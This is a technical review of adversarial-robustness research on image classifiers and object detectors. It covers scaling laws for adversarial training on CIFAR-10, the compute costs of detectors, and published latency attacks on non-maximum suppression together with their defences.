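Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a theorem about fitting noisy data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a function's output can change as its input changes. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) gives the result, leaving out logarithmic factors, as

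$$\operatorname{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \gamma\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where n is the number of training examples, d the number of values in each input, p the number of parameters, and γ how far the training error lies below the noise level. Fitting n labels takes about n parameters. Fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that stays small takes about n × d. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 colour values per image, that is the difference between 50,000 parameters and about 154 million.

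The proof shows that a smooth function chosen in advance has only a small chance of matching the random errors in n labels, and that this chance shrinks exponentially with nd. The number of functions available to a model with p parameters grows exponentially with p. The model can therefore include a smooth function that matches the errors only if p is large enough to offset the small chance that any one function does.

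The theorem assumes independent examples and a model whose output changes only gradually as its parameters change, with weights that are not extremely large. It also assumes isoperimetry, meaning that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Nobody has shown that photographs satisfy this. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes the isoperimetry assumption, but the bound can then be much weaker. For general bounded data, it can be as low as the order of n^(1/d), according to *Does Order Matter* (2026). For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so it barely depends on the number of images.

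Even where it applies, the theorem only rules out smooth fits by small models. It doesn't guarantee that a large model will be smooth, because ordinary training minimizes loss on clean images and gives no preference to smooth solutions. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists an ordinary WRN-28-10 with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.00%. The billion-parameter detector that lost 93% of its mAP to AFOG is another example. We also can't use nd as a target size, because the theorem applies only to models that fit the noise in their labels.

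### 320 runs and a nearly flat curve

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan et al., December 2023) reported 320 adversarially trained models, which took more than 10,000 GPU-hours. The WideResNets had between 36 and 266 million parameters. The runs also varied the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps (from one to ten) and the number of epochs (100 or 400). Some added a million synthetic images from a generative model.

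Training compute spanned two orders of magnitude. Debenedetti and colleagues divided this range into 19 bins, took the best robust accuracy in each and fitted

$$\text{accuracy} = 50.86 \times \text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

Accuracy grew with compute with an exponent of only 0.01, so ten times the compute would multiply accuracy by 1.023, raising the best model from 60.14% to about 61.5%. Electricity use grew almost in proportion to compute, with an exponent of 0.95, so it would rise about ninefold.

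The paper does not extrapolate the compute needed for higher accuracy, but it can be calculated from the reported exponent of 0.01. Going from 60.14% to 71% would take (71/60.14)^100, or about 16 million times the compute. If the starting model took 1,500 hours on V100 graphics cards, roughly what the paper reports for one large network, reaching 71% would take about 25 billion hours. These estimates are very sensitive to rounding in the exponent. A true exponent of 0.015 would lower the multiple to about 64,000, and one of 0.005 would raise it to more than 200 trillion.

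Other researchers had already reached 71% when Debenedetti and colleagues published their study, so their fitted curve can't be a limit on adversarial training in general. RobustBench lists a WRN-70-16 from 2023 with 70.69%, while their best comparable run with the same architecture reached 59.92%. The 2023 model trained for 2,000 epochs instead of 400. Five times the compute should have added about one point according to the curve, but the gap was nearly 11 points. Most of the gap probably comes from data, since the 2023 model used a better image generator and tens of millions of synthetic images. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that runs with synthetic data gained more from scale, and that model size mattered more in those runs.

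Part of the gap comes from a failure to reproduce earlier work. They got 59.92% by copying a published recipe whose creators reported 63.58%. They checked the code, architecture and settings and still fell 3.7 points short, which they take as a sign that such recipes depend on small details of the setup. On their own curve, a hundredfold increase in compute adds less than 3.7 points.

The comparison with standard training has weaker support. Debenedetti and colleagues did not train matching ordinary models, but refer to the faster growth others have observed in standard training. Comparing losses would also be fairer than comparing accuracies, which are awkward to fit with a power law because they can't exceed 100%. An ordinary classifier that improves from 95% to 99% removes four-fifths of its errors, yet its accuracy grows by only 4%, so it would have a small exponent too.

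### Smaller networks and more images

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, fits a scaling law to the loss. In 2024 they trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven versions of image generators that varied widely in quality, and the models trained on almost every image only once.

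For perfect synthetic data, one of their fitted laws is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term is the loss due to limited size and the second the loss due to limited data. The last would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Poorer images raise this floor and make extra data less useful. The loss L is TRADES, which adds to the ordinary loss on the clean image a penalty for any difference between the model's outputs on the clean and perturbed versions.

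Training takes about 7,822 × N × D FLOPs, compared with the usual 6 × N × D for language models. The ten-step attack accounts for a factor of about nine. Convolution accounts for the rest because it applies each weight at many positions in the image, about 145 on average by this formula.

For a fixed amount of compute, the law gives the best split between model size and number of images. The optimal number of parameters grows roughly as compute to the power 0.48, and the optimal number of images as compute to the power 0.52. With ten times the compute, the network should therefore be about three times as large and train on a little over three times as many images. For the worst generator, a simpler fit gives a higher exponent for size, 0.73, because adding more poor images helps little.

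The previous record holder, a WRN-70-16 with 70.69% robust accuracy, was too large for its training compute. It had 267 million parameters and trained on 100 million images, counting repeats. With the same compute, a 79-million-parameter WRN-82-8 can train on about 340 million images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained that network and reached 71.59%, which also beat the 71.07% of a modified WRN-70-16. Their largest run, a WRN-94-16 trained on 500 million images, reached 73.71%.

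The table breaks down the loss that the law predicts for each run. These estimates use the published constants and assume that all three runs used images of the same quality as the best generator's and never repeated an image.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Compute (10²⁰ FLOP) | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Floor | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
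| WRN-70-16 | 267 | 2.1 | 0.064 | 0.109 | 0.561 | 70.69% |
| WRN-82-8 | 79 | 2.1 | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.561 | 71.59% |
| WRN-94-16 | 366 | 14 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.561 | 73.71% |

The smaller network's size reduces its accuracy a little more than the old record holder's did, but the extra data slightly more than makes up for this. The predicted difference is only about 0.4 points, so chance or other training details may account for some of the measured 0.9-point difference.

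Training a model somewhat larger or smaller than the optimal size adds little compute. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network half the optimal size can reach the same loss with about 10% more training compute. The extra training is worthwhile for a model that will run many times, since the smaller network needs half the arithmetic per image.

### A ceiling near 90%

Most of the loss in the table is a floor that neither a larger model nor more images of the same quality can reduce. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss to accuracy with a linear formula, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L, where L is the loss. With the best generator they tested, the floor is 0.561, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 84%. With perfect synthetic images, the floor falls to 0.48, or about 90% accuracy.

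They estimate that getting there would require about 10³⁰ FLOPs, roughly 700 million times the compute of their largest run. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 H100-class processors. By the same formulas, the best network for that budget would have about 3 trillion parameters and need about 45 trillion images.

The ceiling is a long extrapolation from models with at most about 74% accuracy. A second law, which models data quality differently, gives a floor of 0.52 with perfect data, which corresponds to about 87% accuracy. Both laws describe one training method and one family of networks, so a better method could have a different ceiling.

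To find out whether the remaining errors are avoidable, the researchers looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best model. Three members of the team labelled the perturbed images and then the clean originals. On average, they labelled about 64% of the perturbed images correctly. Assuming they would also have correctly labelled all 7,371 images that the model got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

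Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the attacked images as invalid because too few of the four labellers (the three people and GPT-4) recognised the original class. In 39% of these, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, such as "dog" for an image labelled "horse". Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy rises to 96.46%.

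This makes a good case that 100% is the wrong target for this test, but it is weaker support for a ceiling of exactly 90%. Three people from the research team are a small sample, and the images they saw were computed to fool the network rather than humans. The model's ceiling concerns attacks on the model itself, so the two percentages measure different things and their agreement could be a coincidence.

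### The same slope at a higher level

Both studies conclude that compute alone will not solve the problem. Their slopes are also closer than their headline results suggest. From WRN-82-8 to WRN-94-16, compute rose about sevenfold and robust accuracy rose by 2.1 points. In the form Debenedetti and colleagues used, that is an exponent of about 0.015, which is only slightly steeper than theirs, and rounding could explain the difference.

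Better and more plentiful synthetic images raised the level of the curve, improving accuracy by far more than extra compute did in either study. Debenedetti and colleagues could not have seen this in their fit, which has no term for data quality and relied on at most a million synthetic images. Their results are best read as a warning about adding compute to a fixed recipe, while those of Bartoldson and colleagues also show how to improve the recipe.

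The studies are not fully independent. Bhavya Kailkhura of Livermore is an author of both, and both rely on WideResNets and CIFAR-10.

### Vision transformers and the current record

The highest published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 appears to be 74.97%, reported by Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They compare it only with the older result of 71.07%, but it also exceeds the 73.71% reported by Bartoldson and colleagues. RobustBench's list of downloadable models omits their model and still ranks the WRN-94-16 first, so the new figure lacks that independent check.

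Their vision transformers use patches two pixels wide and trained on 50 million synthetic images mixed with the real ones:

| Model | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

ViT-L/2 trains about 3.3 times as slowly as ViT-B/2, so the models in the second and third rows took similar amounts of time to train. Training the smaller model for longer gave the better result, as one would expect from the law for WideResNets. The model in the last row had about 16 times as much training as the one in the first and scored 3.7 points higher, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.018. The transformers therefore seem to lie on a slightly higher curve than the WideResNets, with a similar slope.

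It is harder to say how much of the record is due to architecture. Wu, Song and colleagues give half as many operations for WRN-70-16 as Debenedetti and colleagues do, so they evidently count a multiplication and an addition as one operation. With this corrected, the record run took roughly 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs, about a third more than the largest WideResNet run. At the slopes seen so far, the extra compute would add less than half a point, but the actual lead is 1.3 points.

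Adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* finds that robust CIFAR-10 models score 4.8 to 7.8 points below ordinary models with the same architecture.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (September 2025) reports a scaling law in which each tenfold increase in parameters lowers the average attack success rate by 13.4 percentage points. Size appears to matter much more here than under AutoAttack, where robustness grows slowly. But the average includes random perturbations, geometric masks and standard sets of damaged or restyled photographs, none of which uses the model's gradients. The result mainly concerns tolerance of unusual images, so it doesn't contradict the AutoAttack results.

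Bartoldson and colleagues proposed extending their scaling law to vision transformers on ImageNet, but no one seems to have done so. The closest recent work, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), measures how the compute needed to adversarially train language classifiers to a fixed target grows with model size.

### From 32-pixel images to detectors

The numbers in these laws don't apply to detectors. A detector at 640 pixels receives 400 times as many colour values as a CIFAR-10 classifier, and it must locate and classify several objects. The 90% ceiling depends on which perturbations can change what a tiny image shows. At ε = 8, an attack can turn a blurry 32-pixel horse into something like a dog. The same budget may do this less often to a large, sharp object in a street scene, or more often to a distant pedestrian a few pixels tall. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that such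 invalid images also occur at ImageNet's resolution, but nobody has measured how common they are in detection benchmarks.

A convolutional network's compute grows by the same factor of 400. Training the WRN-94-16 on 500 million 640-pixel images would take nearly 6 × 10²³ FLOPs, about 150 times the estimate for AdvXL's largest model.

The balance between size and data is more likely to carry over, since AdvXL's runs on ImageNet showed a similar pattern with a different architecture. If it does, data will usually limit a robust detector before size does. At 5 million images, the size of the smallest dataset used to fit the CIFAR-10 law, doubling the images would add about 2.4 points of robust accuracy, while doubling a 79-million-parameter network would add about one. COCO has only 118,000 training images, and labelling boxes is slow. This shortage of data fits Li and colleagues' finding that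 longer adversarial training on detection images could not replace a robust backbone.

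## The cost of running a large detector

A developer trains a detector once, but the detector then has to process every frame its camera records. A camera at 30 frames a second produces about 946 million frames a year. YOLOv8x needs about 258 billion operations per frame, or 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP a year. Fifteen cameras running YOLOv8x would use about as much compute in a year as the estimated total for training AdvXL's billion-parameter ViT-g/14. Reaching that total with YOLOv8n would take about 450 cameras.

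A larger detector chosen for its resistance to adversarial perturbations uses more compute on every frame, whereas adversarial training does not increase the compute needed to run a detector. Many detectors also run on small devices in vehicles and cameras, where the time available for each frame limits the detector's size.

### Thirty frames a second

A camera running at 30 frames a second produces a new frame every 33.3 milliseconds (ms). On one processor, a detector can serve three cameras if it takes 10 ms per frame, but only one camera if it takes 20 ms.

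Schoof, Koffas and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond PhantomSponges*, timed four sizes of YOLOv5, an older Ultralytics series, on an RTX 2080 Ti, a desktop graphics card. The nano model took 9.8 ms per image, the small 9.4, the medium 12.1 and the large 17.7. One card could therefore serve three cameras with the nano or small model, two with the medium and one with the large. The large model took less than twice as long as the nano, probably because a single image doesn't use a fast card's full capacity and fixed overheads hide much of the difference.

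The same detector runs much more slowly on small devices than on a desktop graphics card. In *Can't Slow me Down*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) timed YOLOv8s, the second-smallest YOLOv8 model, using TensorRT, Nvidia's software for speeding up trained models. It took 2.9 ms per frame on an RTX 4070 Ti Super, a newer desktop card, which is fast enough for 11 cameras. It took 18.2 ms on the Orin NX and 42.2 ms on the Xavier NX, two of Nvidia's Jetson boards, which are small computers for robots and vehicles. The Orin NX can serve one camera, and the Xavier NX can process only about 24 frames a second.

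The next table uses the Orin NX figure to estimate times for the smallest and largest YOLOv8 models, assuming that time is proportional to the number of operations. The memory column is the number of parameters multiplied by four bytes.

| Model | Time per frame on Jetson Orin NX | Cameras at 30 frames a second | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | about 5.5 ms (estimate) | about 6 | 13 MB |
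| YOLOv8s | 18.2 ms (measured) | 1 | 45 MB |
| YOLOv8x | about 164 ms (estimate) | none (about 6 frames a second) | 273 MB |

Overheads would probably make YOLOv8n slower than this, and YOLOv8x may use the hardware more efficiently and run somewhat faster. Both also need memory for the intermediate features they compute.

The billion-parameter EVA version of DINO needs about 4.1 GB for its weights alone. In Yahn and colleagues' experiments, one step of the AFOG attack on this model took 5.4 seconds on an A100. Each step includes one forward pass of the detector. Even if the forward pass took only a tenth of that time, an A100 would process fewer than two frames a second.

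### Flooding the duplicate-removal step

The network takes about the same time for every image of a given size, but the work in non-maximum suppression grows with the square of the number of candidate boxes, because it compares them in pairs. An ordinary street scene gives YOLOv5 about 100 candidates, so a table of all pairs has 10,000 entries. With 24,000 candidates, the table has 576 million. A latency attack perturbs the image so that the detector reports thousands of phantom objects, which slows this step.

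Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Overload*, approximate the time as

$$T \approx \begin{cases} \alpha\,|C|^2 & \text{if } |C| > N \\ T_{\text{base}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where |C| is the number of candidates and α, N and T_base depend on the hardware. Below N candidates, fixed overheads dominate and extra boxes cost almost nothing.

Earlier attacks also shrank the phantom boxes so that fewer overlapped and more survived. Chen and colleagues found that the number of candidate boxes could raise the time about 20-fold, while the number of surviving boxes changed it only about twofold. Their attack, Overload, therefore aims only to raise confidence scores. It divides the image into a grid and concentrates on cells with room for more phantom boxes.

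On a Jetson NX board, Overload raised the median time per image from 16.4 to 217.8 ms for YOLOv5s and from 11.5 to 128.9 ms for YOLOv5n. In a stream of 1,000 adversarial images, YOLOv5s fell from 43.5 to 4.3 frames a second and YOLOv5n from 50.0 to 7.4. When only a quarter of the images were adversarial, YOLOv5s still ran at just 12.3 frames a second. On a more powerful A100, the time per image rose from 16 to 54 ms, a smaller delay than on the Jetson but still over the 33.3 ms deadline.

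The attacker needs the model's weights, and the attack is easy to notice because it also reduces mAP to almost zero. PhantomSponges, the attack that Schoof and colleagues modified, is designed to keep the real detections and needs only one perturbation for all frames.

### More phantom boxes on larger models

Schoof and colleagues changed PhantomSponges to reduce the overlap between boxes directly. Their best-known figure is a 550% rise in duplicate-removal time on YOLOv5s, from 0.8 to 5.2 ms. Total detection time rose by only about half, from 9.5 to 14.2 ms. The original attack failed completely at those settings, but at others it raised duplicate-removal time to 7.5 ms, more than the new version did at any setting on this model. The new version's main advantage is that it preserves more of the real detections.

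The table shows how the new version affects all four detector sizes under the same settings and perturbation limit. Arrows go from results on clean images to results on attacked images, and the clean times come from a second set of measurements.

| Model | Candidates | Duplicate removal (ms) | Total time (ms) | Original detections kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 nano | 83 → 8,615 | 1.1 → 3.6 | 11.0 → 13.6 | 55% |
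| YOLOv5 small | 102 → 12,485 | 0.8 → 6.6 | 9.5 → 15.5 | 51% |
| YOLOv5 medium | 113 → 13,173 | 0.8 → 7.5 | 12.3 → 19.2 | 47% |
| YOLOv5 large | 125 → 14,061 | 1.1 → 11.2 | 17.8 → 28.4 | 42% |

Here, larger models produced more phantom boxes, took longer to remove them and lost more real objects. Schoof and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest, but did not test, that larger models respond to finer features, including those in the perturbation.

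The extra time seems to come from the number of boxes rather than from anything else about the larger models. At another setting, the large model had 13,134 candidates and took 7.6 ms to remove duplicates, almost the same as the medium model in the table. Overload shows a similar pattern over a smaller range of sizes, with more than 20,000 phantom objects on over 90% of images for YOLOv5s but only about 60% for YOLOv5n.

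All four models in the table still met the 33.3 ms deadline for one camera. However, a card serving three cameras with the small model would have to drop one camera, as would a card serving two with the medium model.

The choice of model family matters far more than size. Wang and colleagues ran Overload on the small versions of YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 with TensorRT:

| Device | YOLOv5s (ms) | YOLOv8s (ms) |
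|---|---|---|
| RTX 4070 Ti Super | 6.3 → 28.6 | 2.9 → 4.0 |
| Jetson Orin NX | 19.2 → 87.7 | 18.2 → 21.7 |
| Jetson Xavier NX | 30.8 → 418.5 | 42.2 → 45.7 |

YOLOv8s did not resist the perturbation itself. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the median adversarial image made it produce 8,313 of a possible 8,400 candidates. But YOLOv5 can produce up to 25,200 candidates for a 640-pixel image, three times as many, and so up to nine times as many pairs to compare. Within each family, the maximum is the same for every model size.

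### Are these attacks practical?

*Latency NMS Attacks* (2025) later tested Overload, both versions of PhantomSponges and the older Daedalus attack. It reports smaller slowdowns than the original papers claimed and concludes that applications can tolerate them.

Gu, Gao and colleagues (*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, 2026) describe the evaluation, which covered 15 YOLO models and seven hardware platforms. They point out that its conclusion about hardware comes from timing the duplicate-removal step on artificial boxes, not from running every attack on every platform. The time limits were 100 to 500 ms, which is 3 to 15 times the 33.3 ms available per frame at 30 frames a second, so a delay within those limits could still make a detector drop frames.

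Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the 218 ms that Chen and colleagues measured on one Jetson and the 419 ms that Wang and colleagues measured on another. The evaluation found that no reachable number of boxes would exceed its time limits if duplicate removal ran on a graphics processor. On an ordinary processor, attacks on YOLOv5 could reach a two-second limit, while attacks on YOLOv8 stayed under 500 ms. Differences in software and settings may explain the conflict. Gu and colleagues note that the original studies left out several settings that strongly affect the delay, including the confidence threshold and the limit on candidates.

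### Defences against latency attacks

Schoof and colleagues resized each image's height by a random factor after the attacker had added the perturbation. On the large model, shrinking the height to between 65% and 80% of the original cut duplicate-removal time from 11.2 to 1.1 ms, its normal level. The model also kept 76% of its original detections, up from 42% without resizing. Enlarging the image worked less well, and duplicate removal still took about 3 ms.

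Resizing disrupts the fine pattern of the perturbation, as it did with AFOG, and takes no training. However, Schoof and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises the perturbation over many random sizes, or report results for resized clean images.

Adversarial training prevents the phantom boxes from appearing in the first place. The method of Wang and colleagues, presented at a conference in 2025, perturbs mainly the background of each training image, where phantom objects appear first. The perturbations raise the objectness loss, and training continues until the number of boxes under attack is low enough for the device:

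$$\alpha\,\frac{|C|^2}{S} + \beta\,\frac{|C|}{B} < T - T_{\text{backbone}}$$

The left side is the time taken to remove duplicates. S is the speed at which the device computes overlaps, B is the speed of data transfer between its graphics and main processors, and α and β are constants. The right side is the time per frame minus the time the network takes. If the network takes 18 ms, about 15 ms remain at 30 frames a second.

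On PASCAL VOC, this training raised YOLOv5s's AP50 under Overload from 4.5% to 53.3% and lowered its clean AP50 from 73.3% to 68.9%. For YOLOv8s, AP50 under attack rose from 7.7% to 66.5%, but clean AP50 fell by almost 10 points. The trained YOLOv5s took 31.0 ms per adversarial image on the Xavier NX, compared with 418.5 ms for the ordinary version. Wang and colleagues also report that speed on the Orin NX rose from 13 to 43 frames a second. They trained only small models, so their results don't show whether a larger one would gain more.

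Limiting the number of boxes is simpler, but it saves time only if the limit applies before the slow step, the removal of duplicates. *Latency NMS Attacks* lowered the maximum number of final detections from 300 to 10. According to Gu and colleagues, this cut the number of boxes reported under attack from 152–300 to 6–8. It did not reduce the work of removing duplicates, because the software applies this limit afterwards. A limit of 10 is also too low for many street scenes. Keeping at most 1,000 candidates before the comparison would cap the table of pairs at a million entries, but it could discard real objects in a crowded scene.

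This attack does not work on detectors without non-maximum suppression. Wang and colleagues found that the running times of DETR and RT-DETR hardly changed as the number of objects rose from 0 to 100. YOLO26 can also run without non-maximum suppression.

The attacker can then target the tracker, which links detections between frames by comparing each new box with every object it is already tracking. *TrackFlood* (2026) floods this stage. Gu and colleagues report its results for YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR on a Jetson AGX Orin, a more powerful board. The detectors' own running times stayed within 1% of normal. With ε = 8 and a common tracker, total time rose by 9–47% and no frame missed the 33 ms deadline. With ε = 32 and another tracker, total time rose up to 13.5-fold and every frame missed the deadline.

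A limit on detections only partly protects the tracker, because the tracker keeps unmatched objects for a while in case they reappear. If it keeps them for 30 frames and receives 300 false boxes in each frame, it may have to follow 9,000 objects.

### Compressed models

Developers can also shrink a trained detector so that it takes less memory and compute to run. Quantisation stores the weights in fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 8 reduces YOLOv8x's weights from 273 MB to 68 MB. Pruning removes weights or whole channels that contribute little, and distillation trains a small model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one.

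Quantisation does not stop Overload. Gu and colleagues report that its perturbations transferred to 8-bit versions of the models, although they failed on other model sizes. This makes sense, because rounding changes each weight only slightly and leaves much the same weaknesses. Wang and colleagues found that adversarial training still protected YOLOv5s after conversion to TensorRT. On the Orin NX, the adversarially trained model took 19.9 ms per adversarial image, compared with 87.7 ms for the ordinary version. The converted models kept 32-bit weights, so the result doesn't show whether the protection would survive quantisation.

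Gu and colleagues cite a study of battery-powered sensors in which pruning cut energy use under attack from about 4 times the normal level to about 1.3 times. This result concerns energy use rather than detection accuracy, so a pruned detector might still miss objects under an ordinary attack. Developers also often fine-tune a pruned model to recover accuracy, which can undo earlier adversarial training. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning a robust backbone at too high a learning rate had this effect.

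Distillation gives the small model new weights, so it may inherit neither the large model's weaknesses nor its robustness. If the small model learns only from clean images, its training doesn't directly reward resistance to perturbed ones. The feature-matching objective that Morshuis and colleagues used for ViTDet might be adapted to do so. Either way, developers would need to attack the small model directly to find out how robust it is.

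### Attacks on a family of released models

Developers often release a large model together with smaller versions, which device makers then install. An attacker who has only the large model can still degrade the smaller ones. Adversarial images made using the large model removed most of the smaller version's mAP in both the YOLOv8 tests on COCO and the equal-budget ResNet tests.

If the small model's weights are also public, the attacker can attack it directly and doesn't need transfer. Transfer matters more when a device maker has fine-tuned the small model on private data and kept the new weights secret. The YOLOv8 experiments did not cover this case, and fine-tuning might weaken the transfer. Transfer also matters when one printed pattern or perturbation has to work on devices with different model sizes.

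Latency attacks are less of a threat here. Chen and colleagues saw no transfer between sizes of YOLOv5, and *Latency NMS Attacks* found none between models of the same family. One likely reason is that these attacks need thousands of phantom boxes at once. If a tenth of 24,000 boxes carried over to another model, that model would have only 1% as many pairs to compare. Schoof and colleagues found that YOLOv5s took only 1.1 ms with about 2,400 candidates, compared with 0.8 ms for a clean image.

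An attacker can get around this by optimising one image against several models. Chen and colleagues did so for YOLOv3 and YOLOv5s, and the median image produced 14,796 candidates on the first and 22,755 on the second, close to the results of attacking each model separately. They did not try it on several sizes of one family, but an attacker could if all the sizes are public. Device makers should therefore test a small model against images optimised on all the released sizes together, as well as images optimised on the largest alone.
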